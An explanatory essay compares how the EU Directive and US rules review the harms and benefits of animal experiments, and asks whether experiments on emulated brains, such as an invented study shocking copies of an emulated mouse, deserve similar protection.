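# Harm-benefit analysis of animal experiments as a model for experiments on emulated minds

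## How animal experiments are reviewed in Europe and the United States

Harm-benefit analysis is a step in the official review of animal experiments. Before an experiment begins, reviewers judge whether its expected result justifies the pain and distress the animals will undergo. European Union law requires this step. The United States has its own long-established review system, but the role of benefit in it is much less clear. Both systems permit harm to subjects that cannot consent, and experience with them may help in reviewing experiments on brain emulations, which are computer models that reproduce the working of a particular brain. Such experiments would raise the same problem if emulations can suffer.

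Both systems build on the 3Rs, three ways to make experiments less cruel that two British scientists, William Russell and Rex Burch, set out in *The Principles of Humane Experimental Technique* (1959). Replacement means using no animals where another method will do, reduction means using no more animals than the question needs, and refinement means hurting those animals as little as possible. The 3Rs cover how an experiment is done but not whether its aim is worthwhile, so a scientist who applies them perfectly may still run a painful experiment on many animals for a result that nobody much needs. In a harm-benefit analysis, reviewers therefore weigh the harm that remains against the experiment's expected benefit.

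### A project under the Directive

*Directive 2010/63/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010), hereafter the Directive, governs animal experiments in the European Union. It requires member states to pass national laws that meet its terms, so a laboratory in Lyon deals in practice with French rules and a French office. This office, which the Directive calls the competent authority, evaluates each project and decides whether to authorise it.

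The process starts with an application (Article 37). The research establishment, or the person responsible for the project, submits the proposal, a summary for lay readers and the supporting information listed in an annex to the Directive. Under Article 36, a project may go ahead only if it has both prior authorisation and a favourable evaluation. Article 42 shows why these are separate conditions. It lets member states offer a simplified administrative route for some routine work, such as tests that regulators require, provided that the project uses no primates and includes no procedure classed as severe. The authority must still evaluate these projects in full.

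Article 38 governs the evaluation. It sets three criteria that every project has to meet. The project needs a scientific or educational justification, or else a law that requires it. Its purposes must justify the use of animals at all. And its design must allow the work to go ahead in the most humane and environmentally sensitive way possible. To find out whether a project meets these criteria, the authority works through six tasks, which the article letters from (a) to (f):

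- (a) evaluate the objectives and the predicted scientific benefits or educational value;
- (b) assess whether the project complies with the 3Rs;
- (c) assign each procedure a severity category, the official grade for how much it hurts;
- (d) carry out the harm-benefit analysis;
- (e) examine any special justification that other articles demand, for instance for using primates or for withholding anaesthesia;
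- (f) decide whether and when to assess the project retrospectively.

The article lists the 3Rs before the weighing of harm and benefit, but it doesn't require authorities to assess them in that order. Still, it is hard to see how an authority could sensibly reverse it. The authority can't know how much harm to weigh until it has settled whether the experiment needs animals, how many, and with what pain relief. Suppose an applicant requests 60 animals where 40 would answer the question. The authority would be wrong to weigh the suffering of all 60 against the expected result, because the extra 20 contribute nothing to it. Even a cure for cancer would not justify using those 20. Compliance with the 3Rs is therefore a condition that no amount of benefit can override, and the weighing applies to the harm that remains once a project has met it.

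A project with a flawless design, the smallest possible number of animals and the best available pain relief can still fail the harm-benefit analysis in (d) if the result is not worth the unavoidable harm. The Directive goes beyond Russell and Burch by requiring this analysis.

Later arguments depend on the wording of (d). The authority must judge, taking ethical considerations into account, whether the animals' suffering, pain and distress are "justified by the expected outcome". The clause ends with "may ultimately benefit human beings, animals or the environment", and the subject of those words is unclear, but it is presumably the outcome. If so, the clause separates the outcome, which is what people will know once the experiment is done, from the benefit, which is the good that this knowledge may later do. On a strict reading, the outcome has to justify the harm, while the benefit only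 has to be possible.

The article sets no threshold and no rate for weighing knowledge against pain, and it doesn't specify which ethical considerations count. Others have tried to provide this guidance. Norecopa's *Harm-Benefit Assessment*, a resource page from the Norwegian centre for the 3Rs, lists guidance from the European Commission, 2015 advice from the British Home Office, and a two-part report that a joint working group of American and European laboratory-animal associations published in 2016.

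The choice of experts also doesn't help much with the ethical part. Article 38(3) requires the authority to consider expertise in four areas in particular: the relevant field of science (including the 3Rs within it), experimental design and statistics, veterinary practice, and the care of the species concerned. It does not list ethics or reserve a place for a member of the public. The words "in particular" leave member states free to add both, and the authority may include the opinions of independent parties. The evaluation must be impartial and, as far as confidentiality allows, transparent.

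The authority has 40 working days from receiving a complete application to evaluate it and communicate a decision. It can extend this period once, by up to 15 working days, if the project is complex. An authorisation lasts at most five years. It covers only the procedures that the authority has evaluated and graded, and it names the establishment, the people responsible and any conditions. To change the project in a way that may make things worse for the animals, the researchers need an amendment to the authorisation, which requires another favourable evaluation. The authority may withdraw the authorisation if it finds that the researchers are not following the terms (Articles 40, 41 and 44).

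### What happens after a European project ends

The authority reviews some projects again after they end. This retrospective assessment, under Article 39, covers whether the project achieved its objectives, what harm it inflicted (the numbers and species of animals, and how severe the procedures were), and anything that could improve the use of the 3Rs in future. The authority works from documents that the researchers supply.

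The European Union requires this assessment for all projects that use non-human primates or include procedures in the severe category. Member states may exempt projects whose procedures are all mild or "non-recovery" (the animal is under general anaesthesia and never wakes up). For projects with moderate procedures on animals other than primates, the authority decides case by case, at task (f) of the original evaluation.

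The assessment under Article 39 covers the actual harm and whether the project achieved its objectives. Article 39 doesn't require the authority to check years later whether patients benefited, and an experiment can achieve every objective without helping anyone. Nor does it require the authority to repeat the harm-benefit analysis with the actual figures, although the assessment would provide much of the information needed to do so.

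The public sees a project mainly through its non-technical summary. The summary states the project's objectives, its predicted harm and benefits, and the number and types of animals. It must also show how the project complies with the 3Rs, without naming the researchers. EU member states used to handle publication themselves. Since January 2021, the amended Article 43 (*Non-technical project summaries*) has required them to send each summary to the European Commission within six months of authorisation, for publication in ALURES, a searchable open database.

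The findings of retrospective assessments are published less reliably than the predictions made before a project. Member states may require each summary to say if a retrospective assessment is planned, and only those that do must add the findings within six months of completing it. According to the European Commission's *Statistics and non-technical project summaries*, fifteen member states have chosen this, including the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden. Germany, France, Italy and Spain have not, so their findings reach the database only if the authorities volunteer them. Article 43 covers only the summaries of authorised projects, so refusals are not recorded there. It requires summaries to include the predicted harm and benefit, but not the authority's reasons for thinking that the benefit justified the harm.

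Britain, now outside the EU, regulates animal experiments under the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986. Its system differs from the EU's mainly in being centralised, with a single government body granting project licences. That body publishes summaries much like the European ones in the Animals in Science Regulation Unit's *Non-technical summaries of projects granted under ASPA* (2025), including summaries of projects due for retrospective assessment. The government was dissatisfied with the clarity of the summaries and retrospective assessments, and commissioned an advisory body, the Animals in Science Committee, to propose improvements. The committee published its advice in October 2025 as *Non-technical summaries and retrospective assessments* (2025).

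### The American committee

In the United States, each research institution reviews its own proposed animal experiments through an Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC), which its chief executive appoints. No government office approves individual experiments.

Two sets of rules govern the committee's work. The first is the Animal Welfare Act of 1966, which Congress strengthened in 1985 and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) enforces. Its provisions on research are in the U.S. Code's *Title 7—Agriculture*, and USDA regulations set out the details. The second is NIH's *Public Health Service Policy on Humane Care and Use of Laboratory Animals* (2015), or PHS Policy. It applies to research that Public Health Service agencies, chief among them the National Institutes of Health (NIH), conduct or fund. NIH's Office of Laboratory Animal Welfare (OLAW) administers it. Many universities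 must follow both sets of rules. The two cover different ranges of animals, which matters a good deal for mice.

Under the Act, a committee needs at least three members. One must be a veterinarian. Another must have no personal or close-family tie to the institution, and represents the general community's interest in the proper treatment of animals. The members together are also expected to "represent society's concerns regarding the welfare of animal subjects". The PHS Policy requires at least five members, including the veterinarian, the outsider, a practising scientist with experience of animal research, and a person whose main concerns lie outside science, such as an ethicist, a lawyer or a member of the clergy.

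One person may fill more than one of these roles. A local lawyer, for example, can count as both the non-scientist and the outsider, and the institution can then fill the remaining four seats with its own scientists and veterinarians. The rules therefore guarantee at least one outside member, but they allow the institution's staff to outvote that person.

Committees quite often approve projects without a vote. Every member receives a list of the proposed projects and can read the descriptions, and any member can demand a review by the full committee. If nobody does, the chair designates at least one qualified member, who may approve the project alone. OLAW's answers to common questions state that a designated reviewer can approve a project, require changes or pass it to the full committee, but cannot reject it. When the full committee meets, approval requires a majority of a quorum. On a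 committee of five, three members make a quorum, and two of them can approve a project.

Committee members with a stake in a project may not take part in approving it. Institutional officials can block a project the committee has approved, but they cannot approve one it has rejected. The committee conducts a complete new review of each continuing project at least every three years and inspects the animal facilities twice a year.

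The Code of Federal Regulations' *Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC)*, the regulation that puts the Animal Welfare Act into practice, contains the fullest list of what the committee must find before it approves an experiment. The procedures must avoid or minimise discomfort, distress and pain. Where they may cause more than slight or momentary pain, the lead researcher must have considered alternatives and must describe the search for them in writing. The researcher must also give written assurance that the work doesn't needlessly duplicate earlier experiments. Animals must receive sedatives, painkillers or anaesthetics for painful procedures unless the researcher justifies withholding them in writing, on scientific grounds, and a veterinarian must help plan these procedures. Staff may never use a paralysing drug without anaesthesia, and they must painlessly kill any animal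 that would otherwise suffer severe or chronic pain that can't be relieved. The remaining items cover housing, medical care, staff training, surgery and methods of killing.

The PHS Policy has a shorter list of seven requirements with much the same content. It is also based on nine U.S. Government Principles, which federal agencies adopted in 1985. Principle III calls for the minimum number of animals that will give valid results and directs researchers to consider mathematical models and computer simulation. Principle IV requires them to avoid or minimise pain where sound science allows. OLAW equates these two principles with the 3Rs and expects committees to apply them, so the European and U.S. positions on the 3Rs are similar.

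### Whether American law requires a weighing

Accounts of the American system often go further and describe the committee as weighing benefit against harm. For example, the MSD Veterinary Manual, a standard reference for veterinarians, describes the review as including an estimate of how likely it is that the value of the new knowledge, or the improvement in human or animal well-being, will exceed any harm to the animals. (The same page attributes the five-member minimum to the Animal Welfare Act, but it comes from the PHS Policy.) This may well be an accurate description of what conscientious committees do, but the legal texts support only a much weaker claim.

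None of the findings in the Act's regulations concerns the value of the research, and two provisions weigh against having committees judge it. With some exceptions, the Act bars the Department of Agriculture from making rules about the design of experiments. Nothing in the regulation allows a committee to "prescribe methods or set standards for the design, performance, or conduct" of research, except where the law specifically authorises this. A committee that wanted to refuse a project because its aim was too slight would need authority from another source.

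The US Animal Welfare Act regulations come closest to requiring a harm-benefit analysis in a clause about what a proposal must contain. The researcher has to describe how the procedures will limit pain to what is unavoidable "for the conduct of scientifically valuable research". The clause assumes that the research is valuable and limits pain to what the study requires. A study that requires more pain may therefore cause more, regardless of how much its result is worth.

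The PHS Policy comes closer to requiring a harm-benefit analysis. Under Principle II, researchers designing and performing procedures should consider how relevant these are to human or animal health, "the advancement of knowledge, or the good of society". Because the three goods are joined by "or", a project that only advances knowledge satisfies the principle, and almost any competent project advances knowledge a little. The principle also doesn't require researchers to weigh relevance against suffering. Only Principle IX connects the two. When a researcher needs an exception to the other principles, for example to withhold pain relief, a review group such as an IACUC should decide "with due regard to Principle II". Reviewers should therefore consider a project's purpose before allowing worse treatment, but the purpose doesn't have to outweigh the harm.

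OLAW holds that NIH's expert panels are responsible for judging the scientific merit of grant applications, and that the committee's main concern is animal welfare. It acknowledges, however, that the two cannot be fully separated. A study that could not show relevance or sound design would presumably be wasteful and so unjustifiable, and a committee may question whether a procedure is scientifically necessary. Research must therefore meet a minimum standard of quality, but for projects that meet it, OLAW describes no further comparison between how good the science is and how much the animals suffer.

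The word "weigh" appears in one text, the National Research Council's *Guide for the Care and Use of Laboratory Animals* (2011). Institutions that take Public Health Service money must base their programmes on this handbook. The *Guide* singles out protocols (the written plans for animal use) that raise special concerns, above all the potential for unrelieved pain or distress. It says that for these and other areas the review committee is "obliged to weigh the objectives of the study against potential animal welfare concerns".

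The PHS Policy requires each project to be consistent with the *Guide* unless the researcher presents an acceptable justification for departing from it. The *Guide*'s duty to weigh therefore applies to committees indirectly, and it probably has real force for the worst experiments. But it has considerable limits. It covers the objectives of a study, which may differ from any good that results. It appears under a heading about special cases, and the phrase "other areas" leaves unclear how far beyond them it extends. Under the same chapter, committees do not normally review scientific merit. And a company that uses animals covered by the Act but takes no Public Health Service funds has no duty under the PHS Policy to follow the *Guide*.

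*Tough decisions about protocol review* (2017), a letter in *Lab Animal*, reports a panel discussion on hard cases. Its signatories came from the two responsible agencies, OLAW and the Department of Agriculture, and from two universities. The letter finds "nothing specific in US regulations concerning a requirement to perform a harm:benefit analysis" and contrasts this with Article 38 of the Directive. It identifies the closest provisions as Principle II, the review criteria of the PHS Policy and a passage of the *Guide* that calls animal research a privilege granted by society.

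In the case that prompted this remark, a trainee surgeon has to complete a research project for a degree. The trainee proposes to close skin wounds in rats, ten for each of two kinds of suture, to find out which is more cost-effective, counting the time for stitching and for care afterwards. Both sutures are already known to work. A European authority would have to decide whether saving some minutes and money justifies operating on twenty rats, and it could refuse on that ground alone. The American panel had more trouble with the case. Members of the audience thought that the study might be acceptable and that the difficulty was choosing the factors by which to judge harm and benefit. The Department of Agriculture's representatives acknowledged that the rules put committees in a tough position, because the regulation bars them from setting standards for research, yet under the statute they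 are expected to represent society's concerns. The representatives proposed asking the researcher exactly what benefit the study would bring. Together with OLAW, they held that a committee must have enough information to understand the benefits before it approves the use of live animals.

In a similar case from the panel, a researcher wants to test a drug that suppresses a certain gene in mice with a model of a human disease. A committee member points to a recent paper suggesting that as the disease advances, the gene shuts off on its own in humans but becomes more active in the mice. Researchers may therefore learn little about people from the study. The officials answered that the committee should have the researcher explain how the paper affects the case for the study, and should come away with a clear understanding of why the findings would be relevant. In both cases the committee is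 expected to ask for an explanation, but the letter gives no guidance on what to do if the explanation is clear and the benefit is very small.

The common account is therefore partly right. American rules require every federally funded project to have a relevant purpose, and the *Guide* also requires committees to weigh that purpose against the animals' pain in troubling cases. Beyond these requirements, a committee must find that the researchers will cause no more pain than their purpose needs, but it has no general duty to ask whether the purpose is worth the pain.

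American rules also have no equivalent of Article 39, so no official has to establish at the end whether an experiment achieved its aim. The inspections and three-yearly reviews check whether work is being done properly and may continue, and a committee can suspend a project that departs from what it approved. Counts of the animals used are also incomplete. According to NIH's *Request for Information on Feasibility of Annual Reporting* (September 2026), institutions' annual reports to OLAW need not include the number of animals. NIH is asking institutions whether they could report yearly totals by species and degree of pain, including mice and rats, for publication online. The consultation runs until 21 December 2026.

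| | The Directive | Animal Welfare Act and its regulations | PHS Policy with the *Guide* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | A competent authority in the member state | The institution's own committee, at least three members | The institution's own committee, at least five members |
| Must reviewers weigh benefit against harm? | Yes, for every project | No | They must consider relevance in every project, and weigh objectives against welfare in cases of special concern |
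| Does anyone check the results afterwards? | Always for primates and severe procedures; for other projects it depends on the authority and on national law | No, only continuing oversight of the work | No, only continuing oversight of the work |

### Brain emulation and the emulated-mouse study

A brain emulation is software that reproduces how a particular brain works closely enough to behave as that brain would. Most computer models in neuroscience instead represent a type of circuit or the brain of a typical member of a species. An emulation of a mouse would model one individual mouse, including what it had learned and what it feared. To behave like that mouse, the emulation would need a body and surroundings, which the computer can also simulate. Because an emulation is software, an operator can save it, run it faster or slower than real time, alter it, and start any number of instances,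 called copies here, from the same saved state. The definition concerns behaviour and leaves open whether an emulation feels anything.

The following case is invented, and its numbers stay the same throughout. A laboratory has an emulation of one mouse in a simulated body and has edited it with the aim of improving learning. To test the edit, the laboratory wants to run 400 copies. It will give 350 of them foot shocks that they can learn to avoid, and 50 of them shocks that they cannot escape. Each copy lives through two simulated days, which take about 29 minutes of real time because the computer runs at 100 times normal speed. At the end, the laboratory deletes every copy. An American committee can suspend a project only at a meeting with a quorum, and if all the copies run at once, the experiment will finish before the committee can assemble. Any effective control therefore has to come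 before the start. If a subject-day is one day lived by one subject, however fast the computer runs, the study comes to 800 subject-days, including 100 for the copies that cannot escape.

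## Which beings the rules protect, and whether emulations would be among them

Reviewers weigh harm only to beings the law protects, which the European and American rules both define by kind of animal. A committee therefore does not have to establish that the particular animals in a project can feel, and it has no duty towards any other kind of being, however much it seems to suffer.

### Protection by kind of animal

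The Directive covers live non-human vertebrates and live cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid. It also covers larvae that feed themselves, such as tadpoles, and mammal foetuses in the last third of their normal development. A younger embryo comes under the rules only if the researchers intend to let it live beyond that stage and their work is likely to make it suffer later. The Directive does not cover other invertebrates, so a laboratory needs no authorisation under it to experiment on fruit flies or crabs.

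A use of a listed animal counts as a "procedure" if it may cause at least as much pain, suffering, distress or lasting harm as the skilled insertion of a needle. The rules still cover an anaesthetised animal, even if it feels no pain. How much an animal can feel matters only later, in Article 13, which requires researchers choosing between suitable procedures to prefer those that use the animals least able to suffer.

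The American Animal Welfare Act excludes rats, mice and birds bred for research. Browning and Veit (2022), in *The sentience shift in animal research*, attribute the exclusion to industry lobbying and note that these animals are among those laboratories use most. The exclusion doesn't reflect a difference in the ability to feel, since the Act covers hamsters. The PHS Policy fills much of the gap because it applies to all live vertebrates, but only where Public Health Service money is involved. No federal law requires a committee to review what a private company does to its mice if the company takes none of that money.

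### How octopuses came to be covered

The European law of 1986 that the Directive replaced covered only vertebrates. Lawmakers added cephalopods in 2010, citing in the preamble "scientific evidence of their ability to experience pain" and other kinds of harm. For foetuses, they claimed only an "increased risk" of experiencing pain in the last third of development. They did not wait for proof in either case, and they acted two years before the Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness, in which a group of neuroscientists stated that mammals, birds and octopuses have the brain structures that generate consciousness.

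It may never be possible to prove that another creature is sentient, meaning capable of experiences such as pleasure and pain, because nobody can observe its feelings directly. Browning and Veit therefore argue that any protection based on sentience involves some precaution. They draw on the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who compares the consequences of the two possible mistakes. Protecting an animal that feels nothing wastes some effort, while denying protection to one that feels may permit suffering on a large scale, so the law should act on weaker evidence than a scientist would want before announcing a discovery. Birch proposes that the law protect a whole order (a broad group such as the octopuses) once sound experiments find one credible sign of sentience in at least one of its species.

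The signs of sentience come from behaviour and physiology. In a 2021 report for the British government, Birch and colleagues considered, among other things, whether an animal tends its wounds, whether it will give up something it wants to avoid a harmful stimulus, and whether painkillers change these responses. They concluded that cephalopods and decapod crustaceans, such as crabs and lobsters, should count as sentient, and Britain recognised both groups in a law on animal sentience the following year. Such evidence can be enough for a legislature to act on, but it doesn't guarantee action, and the Directive still omits decapods.

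### Brain tissue in a dish and human neurons in a mouse

A list of protected animals works badly for beings that biologists build, such as brain organoids, which are small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. The animal rules don't apply to an organoid because it is not a live vertebrate, and they wouldn't apply even if it developed the capacity to suffer.

According to McKeown (2023), in *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey*, researchers could try to find out under what conditions an organoid becomes conscious, and then stay below that point. But to find out, they would have to create conscious organoids, which might suffer. If they don't try, they may cause suffering without knowing it. McKeown would accept the risk and continue the research, without a rule that work must stop if consciousness appears. Useful treatments will probably require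 assembloids (several organoids joined together), and models of some disorders may need tissue that can undergo stress. He justifies continuing by analogy with animal research, where benefit to humans is also used to excuse harm, and concedes that the argument puts humans first in a way that is hard to defend against a charge of speciesism.

The analogy seems to support more caution than McKeown infers from it. A scientist who justifies hurting a mouse by the benefit to humans must first pass a review and then minimize the pain, but the animal rules require neither for an organoid. McKeown's dilemma also applies to software, since a laboratory may have to run an emulated mouse to find out whether it can suffer.

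In September 2026 a Stanford team led by Sergiu Pașca reported the opposite case, animals whose legal status is clear but whose capacities are not. The team bred mice that lacked about 98 per cent of their own cortex (the outer layer of the brain) and hippocampus (a region important for memory), and a few days after birth implanted human cortical organoids in the empty space. *Xenocortical mice* (Farahany and Seth, 2026) reports that three months later the human tissue made up 91.9 per cent of the cortical volume in the seven animals measured. The result is still not a mouse-sized human brain. According to NPR's *Mice with human brain cells offer a tool to study disease* (2026), the team removed some 14 million mouse neurons and added about 4 million human ones, which did not form the usual layers.

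The mice with human tissue could remember which arm of a maze they had already explored, but mice without a cortex could not. They also spent less time in the middle of a dark chamber than either normal mice or mice without a cortex, which researchers usually interpret as anxiety. Farahany and Seth think the animals may well have no experiences, because the waves of activity in the human tissue resemble those of a human foetus in mid-gestation more than those of a waking mouse. They hold this view loosely, since some theories locate basic feeling in the brainstem, which the mice kept, and the tissue could in principle mature further. The team ended its work when the human cells were about six months old, before they could form a connection that some researchers regard as a hallmark of consciousness. Farahany, who served unpaid on the project's outside advisory board, supports that decision.

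All these animals are live vertebrates, so the Directive would cover them as it covers ordinary mice. Neither removing nearly the whole cortex nor adding human tissue would change their protection. Two Stanford committees approved the study, one for stem cells and one for animal care, but Farahany and Seth point out that neither was set up to judge whether an animal's capacities had changed. American state law does not fill this gap. Louisiana and Arizona make it a crime to create a non-human life form with a brain derived mostly from human neural tissue, but both exempt transplants made after birth. Lawmakers presumably assumed that such a transplant would stay small, but the Stanford method shows that it can grow large.

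Farahany and Seth propose independent review whenever research reaches a threshold fixed in advance. A threshold could be a change in the design, such as letting the tissue mature for longer or moving to a new host species, or a finding, such as any sign that an animal has gained abilities beyond those of its species. They also want researchers to run standard tests for welfare and consciousness at fixed intervals. This approach suits emulations better than a list of species does, because reviewers would look at what a particular modification has done.

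### What has been emulated so far

In early March 2026 a co-founder of the start-up Eon Systems posted a video of a simulated fruit fly that walked, groomed itself and fed, and the company's chief executive appeared to confirm that it had uploaded a fly. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the brain model had more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, the connections between neurons. Those connections came from electron microscope images of a real fly's brain. The simulated body ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator.

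The model used very simple neurons, known as "leaky integrate-and-fire" neurons. Each one is in effect a running total that rises with incoming signals, drains away over time and produces a pulse when it crosses a threshold. It omits the neuron's shape and most of its chemistry. Collins (2018), in *The case for emulating insect brains*, had argued that an insect emulation would need much more realistic neurons, and thought such an emulation could be achieved within 20 years.

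The Carboncopies Foundation promotes research on brain emulation, but it rejected the claim that a fruit fly had been uploaded. Its main complaint, in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, concerns the body. Programmers had already built in walking, grooming and balance, and the brain model only switched these routines on and off. With such a body, even a random number generator could produce something that looks like a fly. The glowing neural activity shown beside the fly in the video came from a separate model of the visual system, which was built from a template and trained on a task. Carboncopies would validate an emulation by comparing its internal activity with that of a living fly, both during a task and at rest. It would also check whether the model carried an individual's memories or connection strengths, because a model without them is generic.

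This objection seems to rule out the word "upload". Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced A Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), posted a few days after the video, was more modest and called the fly a work in progress. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* reports that other critics asked how the brain model could control a body without a modelled spinal cord.

A newer map may help with that last problem. In September 2026 Google and the Janelia research campus drew wide attention with a wiring map of a male fruit fly's entire central nervous system, which has more than 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Within days hobbyists had connected models based on the map to video games, and at least one onlooker worried that people were torturing a virtual fly. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demonstrations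 whose code he could find had no complete loop from sensation to movement. The fly that played Beat Saber had learned a single track and made little use of its vision. Mineault states flatly that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. The missing loop is good evidence for the first claim but weaker evidence for the second, since a system might in principle feel something without controlling a body.

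Emulations of mice are much further off. The Allen Institute, a brain research organisation in Seattle, summarised a roadmap in May 2026 that put full emulations of the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish three to eight years away. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, and researchers had modelled only certain regions of its brain, such as a column of 230,000 neurons in the visual cortex. Eon said in March that it planned to emulate a whole mouse brain within two years. That date deserves some scepticism, given what the company's fly turned out to be, and it also matters what Eon would count as success.

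### Sandberg's principle

No existing animal law covers software. The Directive and the PHS Policy both require a live animal, and an emulation is not one, however faithfully it reproduces a mouse. The European Commission could not extend the Directive to emulations on its own. It can update provisions such as care standards and approved methods of killing, but the list of protected animals is in Article 1, which only new legislation can change.

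In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, proposed an interim rule for laboratories that he called a principle of analogy. Researchers should assume that an emulation may have the same mental properties as the animal it copies, and treat it as they would have to treat that animal. An experiment too painful to perform on a living mouse would then be too painful to perform on an emulated one, and an emulation in pain would be due some relief, perhaps a virtual painkiller.

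The case for protecting emulations rests on their similarity to the original brain. In a passage quoted in Cision's *Can software suffer?*, a press release for the paper, Sandberg describes software whose "internal causal structure" is essentially the same as the original brain's. If pain in a mouse arises from the way its neurons affect one another, then a good emulation reproduces what causes pain. Nobody knows whether pain arises this way, and IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), a summary of one of Sandberg's talks, concludes that it is better to be safe than sorry. Birch applies the same reasoning about the consequences of being wrong to animals.

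Schwitzgebel and Garza argue more generally, in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status. On this view, what a brain is made of matters only if it affects the mind, so anyone who would treat an emulated mouse worse than a living one has to say what the living mouse's mind has that the emulation's lacks.

One objection is that caution can waste effort and harm animals. If emulated mice feel nothing, time spent protecting them is wasted, and a laboratory that faces the same paperwork for both might go back to living mice, which almost certainly do feel. Building accurate virtual animals will also probably require tests on real ones first, as Gizmodo reported from one of Sandberg's talks. Birch's version of the principle allows for this objection, since it calls only for cost-effective protection. A sensible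 version of Sandberg's rule would do the same and would never make it harder to run an emulation than to use the animal itself.

It is also unclear how good a model has to be before the rule applies. Eon's fly plainly falls short. But a model of a mouse might reproduce the pain pathways well and everything else badly. Comparing it with a healthy mouse could then mislead in either direction, because the emulation might feel nothing or might be in constant distress that no healthy mouse would experience. The rule is a reasonable starting assumption for good emulations but doesn't help much with bad ones.

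Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, suggests in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that the moral status of emulated people might differ from ours because they can be backed up. He explores a speculative picture in which human choices depend on quantum details that no one could copy, which would make each person irreplaceable. He opposes the irreversible destruction of thoughts and perspectives. On this view, deleting the last copy of an emulated person would be as revolting as a killing, but deleting one of many identical copies might not be. Keeping a saved state may well affect how bad it is for a laboratory to delete an emulated mouse, but it has no obvious bearing on how much a shock hurts the mouse.

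### Whether feeling needs a living body

The animal ethicist Gary Comstock gives a reason to doubt that software can feel. In *Does Claude Need Review Board Protection?* (July 2026), he asks whether the chatbot Claude has the five capacities of what he calls a far-person, a simple mind like that of a dog or a pig. He credits Claude with four, including concepts and causal reasoning. On the fifth, sentience, he has "a considered hunch rather than a proof" that pain requires organic stuff. As far as anyone knows, feelings depend on hormones, on chemicals that adjust how neurons respond, and on signals from inside a body that can be damaged or killed.

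Comstock raises an objection to his own view. Evolution has produced eyes several times from unrelated materials, so perhaps sentience can also arise by more than one route. He replies that an eye extracts information about the outside world, which many mechanisms can do, whereas pain and hunger reflect the condition of the animal's own body. The animal has a stake in that condition because it can die. He argues that software with no body to maintain would have nothing for such signals to represent, but he allows that the question is open.

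This argument is quite persuasive about a chatbot, but an emulated mouse might have a body, and much depends on what the simulation includes. As Carboncopies describes it, Eon's fly body consisted of limbs and movement routines, with no inner state for the brain to protect. A simulated mouse could instead have blood sugar, a temperature, stress hormones and tissue that can be injured. Its brain model would receive signals about all of these and act to keep them within limits, and if it failed, the simulated mouse would die. In that case, pain would serve the same function in the emulation that Comstock says it serves in an animal.

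Comstock could answer that nothing is really at stake, because the computer only calculates what would happen to a body, no tissue is harmed, and the operator can restore the mouse from a saved state. But a living animal that can be rescued can still suffer before the rescue. And if he objects that the injury is only calculated, he is no longer arguing from the function of feelings but from the claim that they need organic material. His evidence for that claim is that every known case of feeling involves organic material. Every known case is also a product of evolution with living cells and a metabolism, so the pattern can't show which of these shared features matters.

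Simulating a body with a working interior therefore addresses the part of the argument about having a stake, but no software could address the part about chemistry. That part remains a serious possibility, though it would have to be close to certain to justify ignoring the suffering of any number of copies, and Comstock himself presents it as a hunch.

### What follows for the emulated mouse

If the laboratory in the emulated-mouse study had the emulation, it could legally start today without authorisation in Europe or committee approval in the United States. The question is whether the evidence that the copies can suffer is as good as the evidence that persuaded lawmakers to protect octopuses.

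A copy's behaviour alone is not evidence of pain in the way that an octopus's is, because the laboratory built the copies to behave like a mouse, while nobody designed the octopus to pass a test for pain. Of the 400 copies, 350 can learn to avoid the shocks, and if they behave like living mice they will also freeze, show fear of the place where the shocks came, and give up food to stay away from it. For this behaviour to count as evidence, someone would have to show that it has the same internal causes as in the living animal, which is the kind of validation that Carboncopies demands.

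The laboratory also needs that validation for its own purposes, because the experiment shows little about how mice learn if the copies' response to shocks arises in a quite different way from a mouse's. But if the response arises in the same way, the laboratory can deny that the copies suffer only by arguing that the material they are made of makes the difference. The case for protecting an emulation therefore gets stronger as the emulation becomes a better scientific tool.

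The edit makes Sandberg's principle harder to apply, because the principle takes the original animal as its guide and no living mouse has this modification. A change meant to improve learning might also make fear stronger or longer-lasting. The laboratory could start by giving one edited and one unedited copy the same mild tests and comparing their responses. A 2021 report by the US National Academies, which Farahany and Seth cite, suggests similar comparisons for animals with transplanted human tissue.

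Treating the copies as mice does not settle which jurisdiction's rules for mice to apply. At an American company with no Public Health Service money, the principle would add no legal duties, because the company has none towards its living mice. The Directive is the more useful standard. Foot shocks exceed its threshold, the pain of inserting a needle, so the laboratory would need a favourable evaluation and an authorisation before starting any copy.

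## Harm: how suffering is graded and how copies would be counted

An authority has to grade how bad a project's harm is before it can weigh that harm. The Directive describes harm as pain, suffering, distress and lasting harm, but doesn't define these separately. Lasting harm presumably covers an injury or disability that remains after the pain has gone. The clause in Article 38 that requires a harm-benefit analysis lists only suffering, pain and distress. A very literal reviewer could therefore count a painless permanent disability when grading the harm but ignore it when weighing the harm, though lawmakers probably didn't intend that.

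### The four severity categories

Annex VIII of the Directive grades procedures by the intensity and duration of the pain the animal is likely to feel. A procedure is mild if the pain is mild and short. It is moderate if the pain is moderate and short, or mild and long-lasting. It is severe if the pain is severe for any duration, or moderate and long-lasting. The annex does not specify how many hours or days count as long-lasting. Harm to the animal's general condition can also determine the grade. A separate category, "non-recovery", covers procedures in which the animal never wakes from the anaesthetic.

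The annex gives examples for each category, and some interventions appear in all three grades:

| Intervention | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confinement in a metabolic cage, which collects urine and droppings | Less than 24 hours | Up to 5 days, with moderate restriction of movement | A prolonged period, with severe restriction of movement |
| Tumours | No detectable ill effects | Moderate pain, distress or interference with normal behaviour | Progressive, lethal disease with long-lasting moderate pain |
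| Breeding genetically altered animals | Mild effects | Moderate effects | Severe and persistent impairment, as in models of Huntington's disease |
| Unpleasant stimuli | Brief, mild and possible to avoid | Impossible to escape, with moderate distress | Inescapable electric shock, for example to produce learned helplessness |

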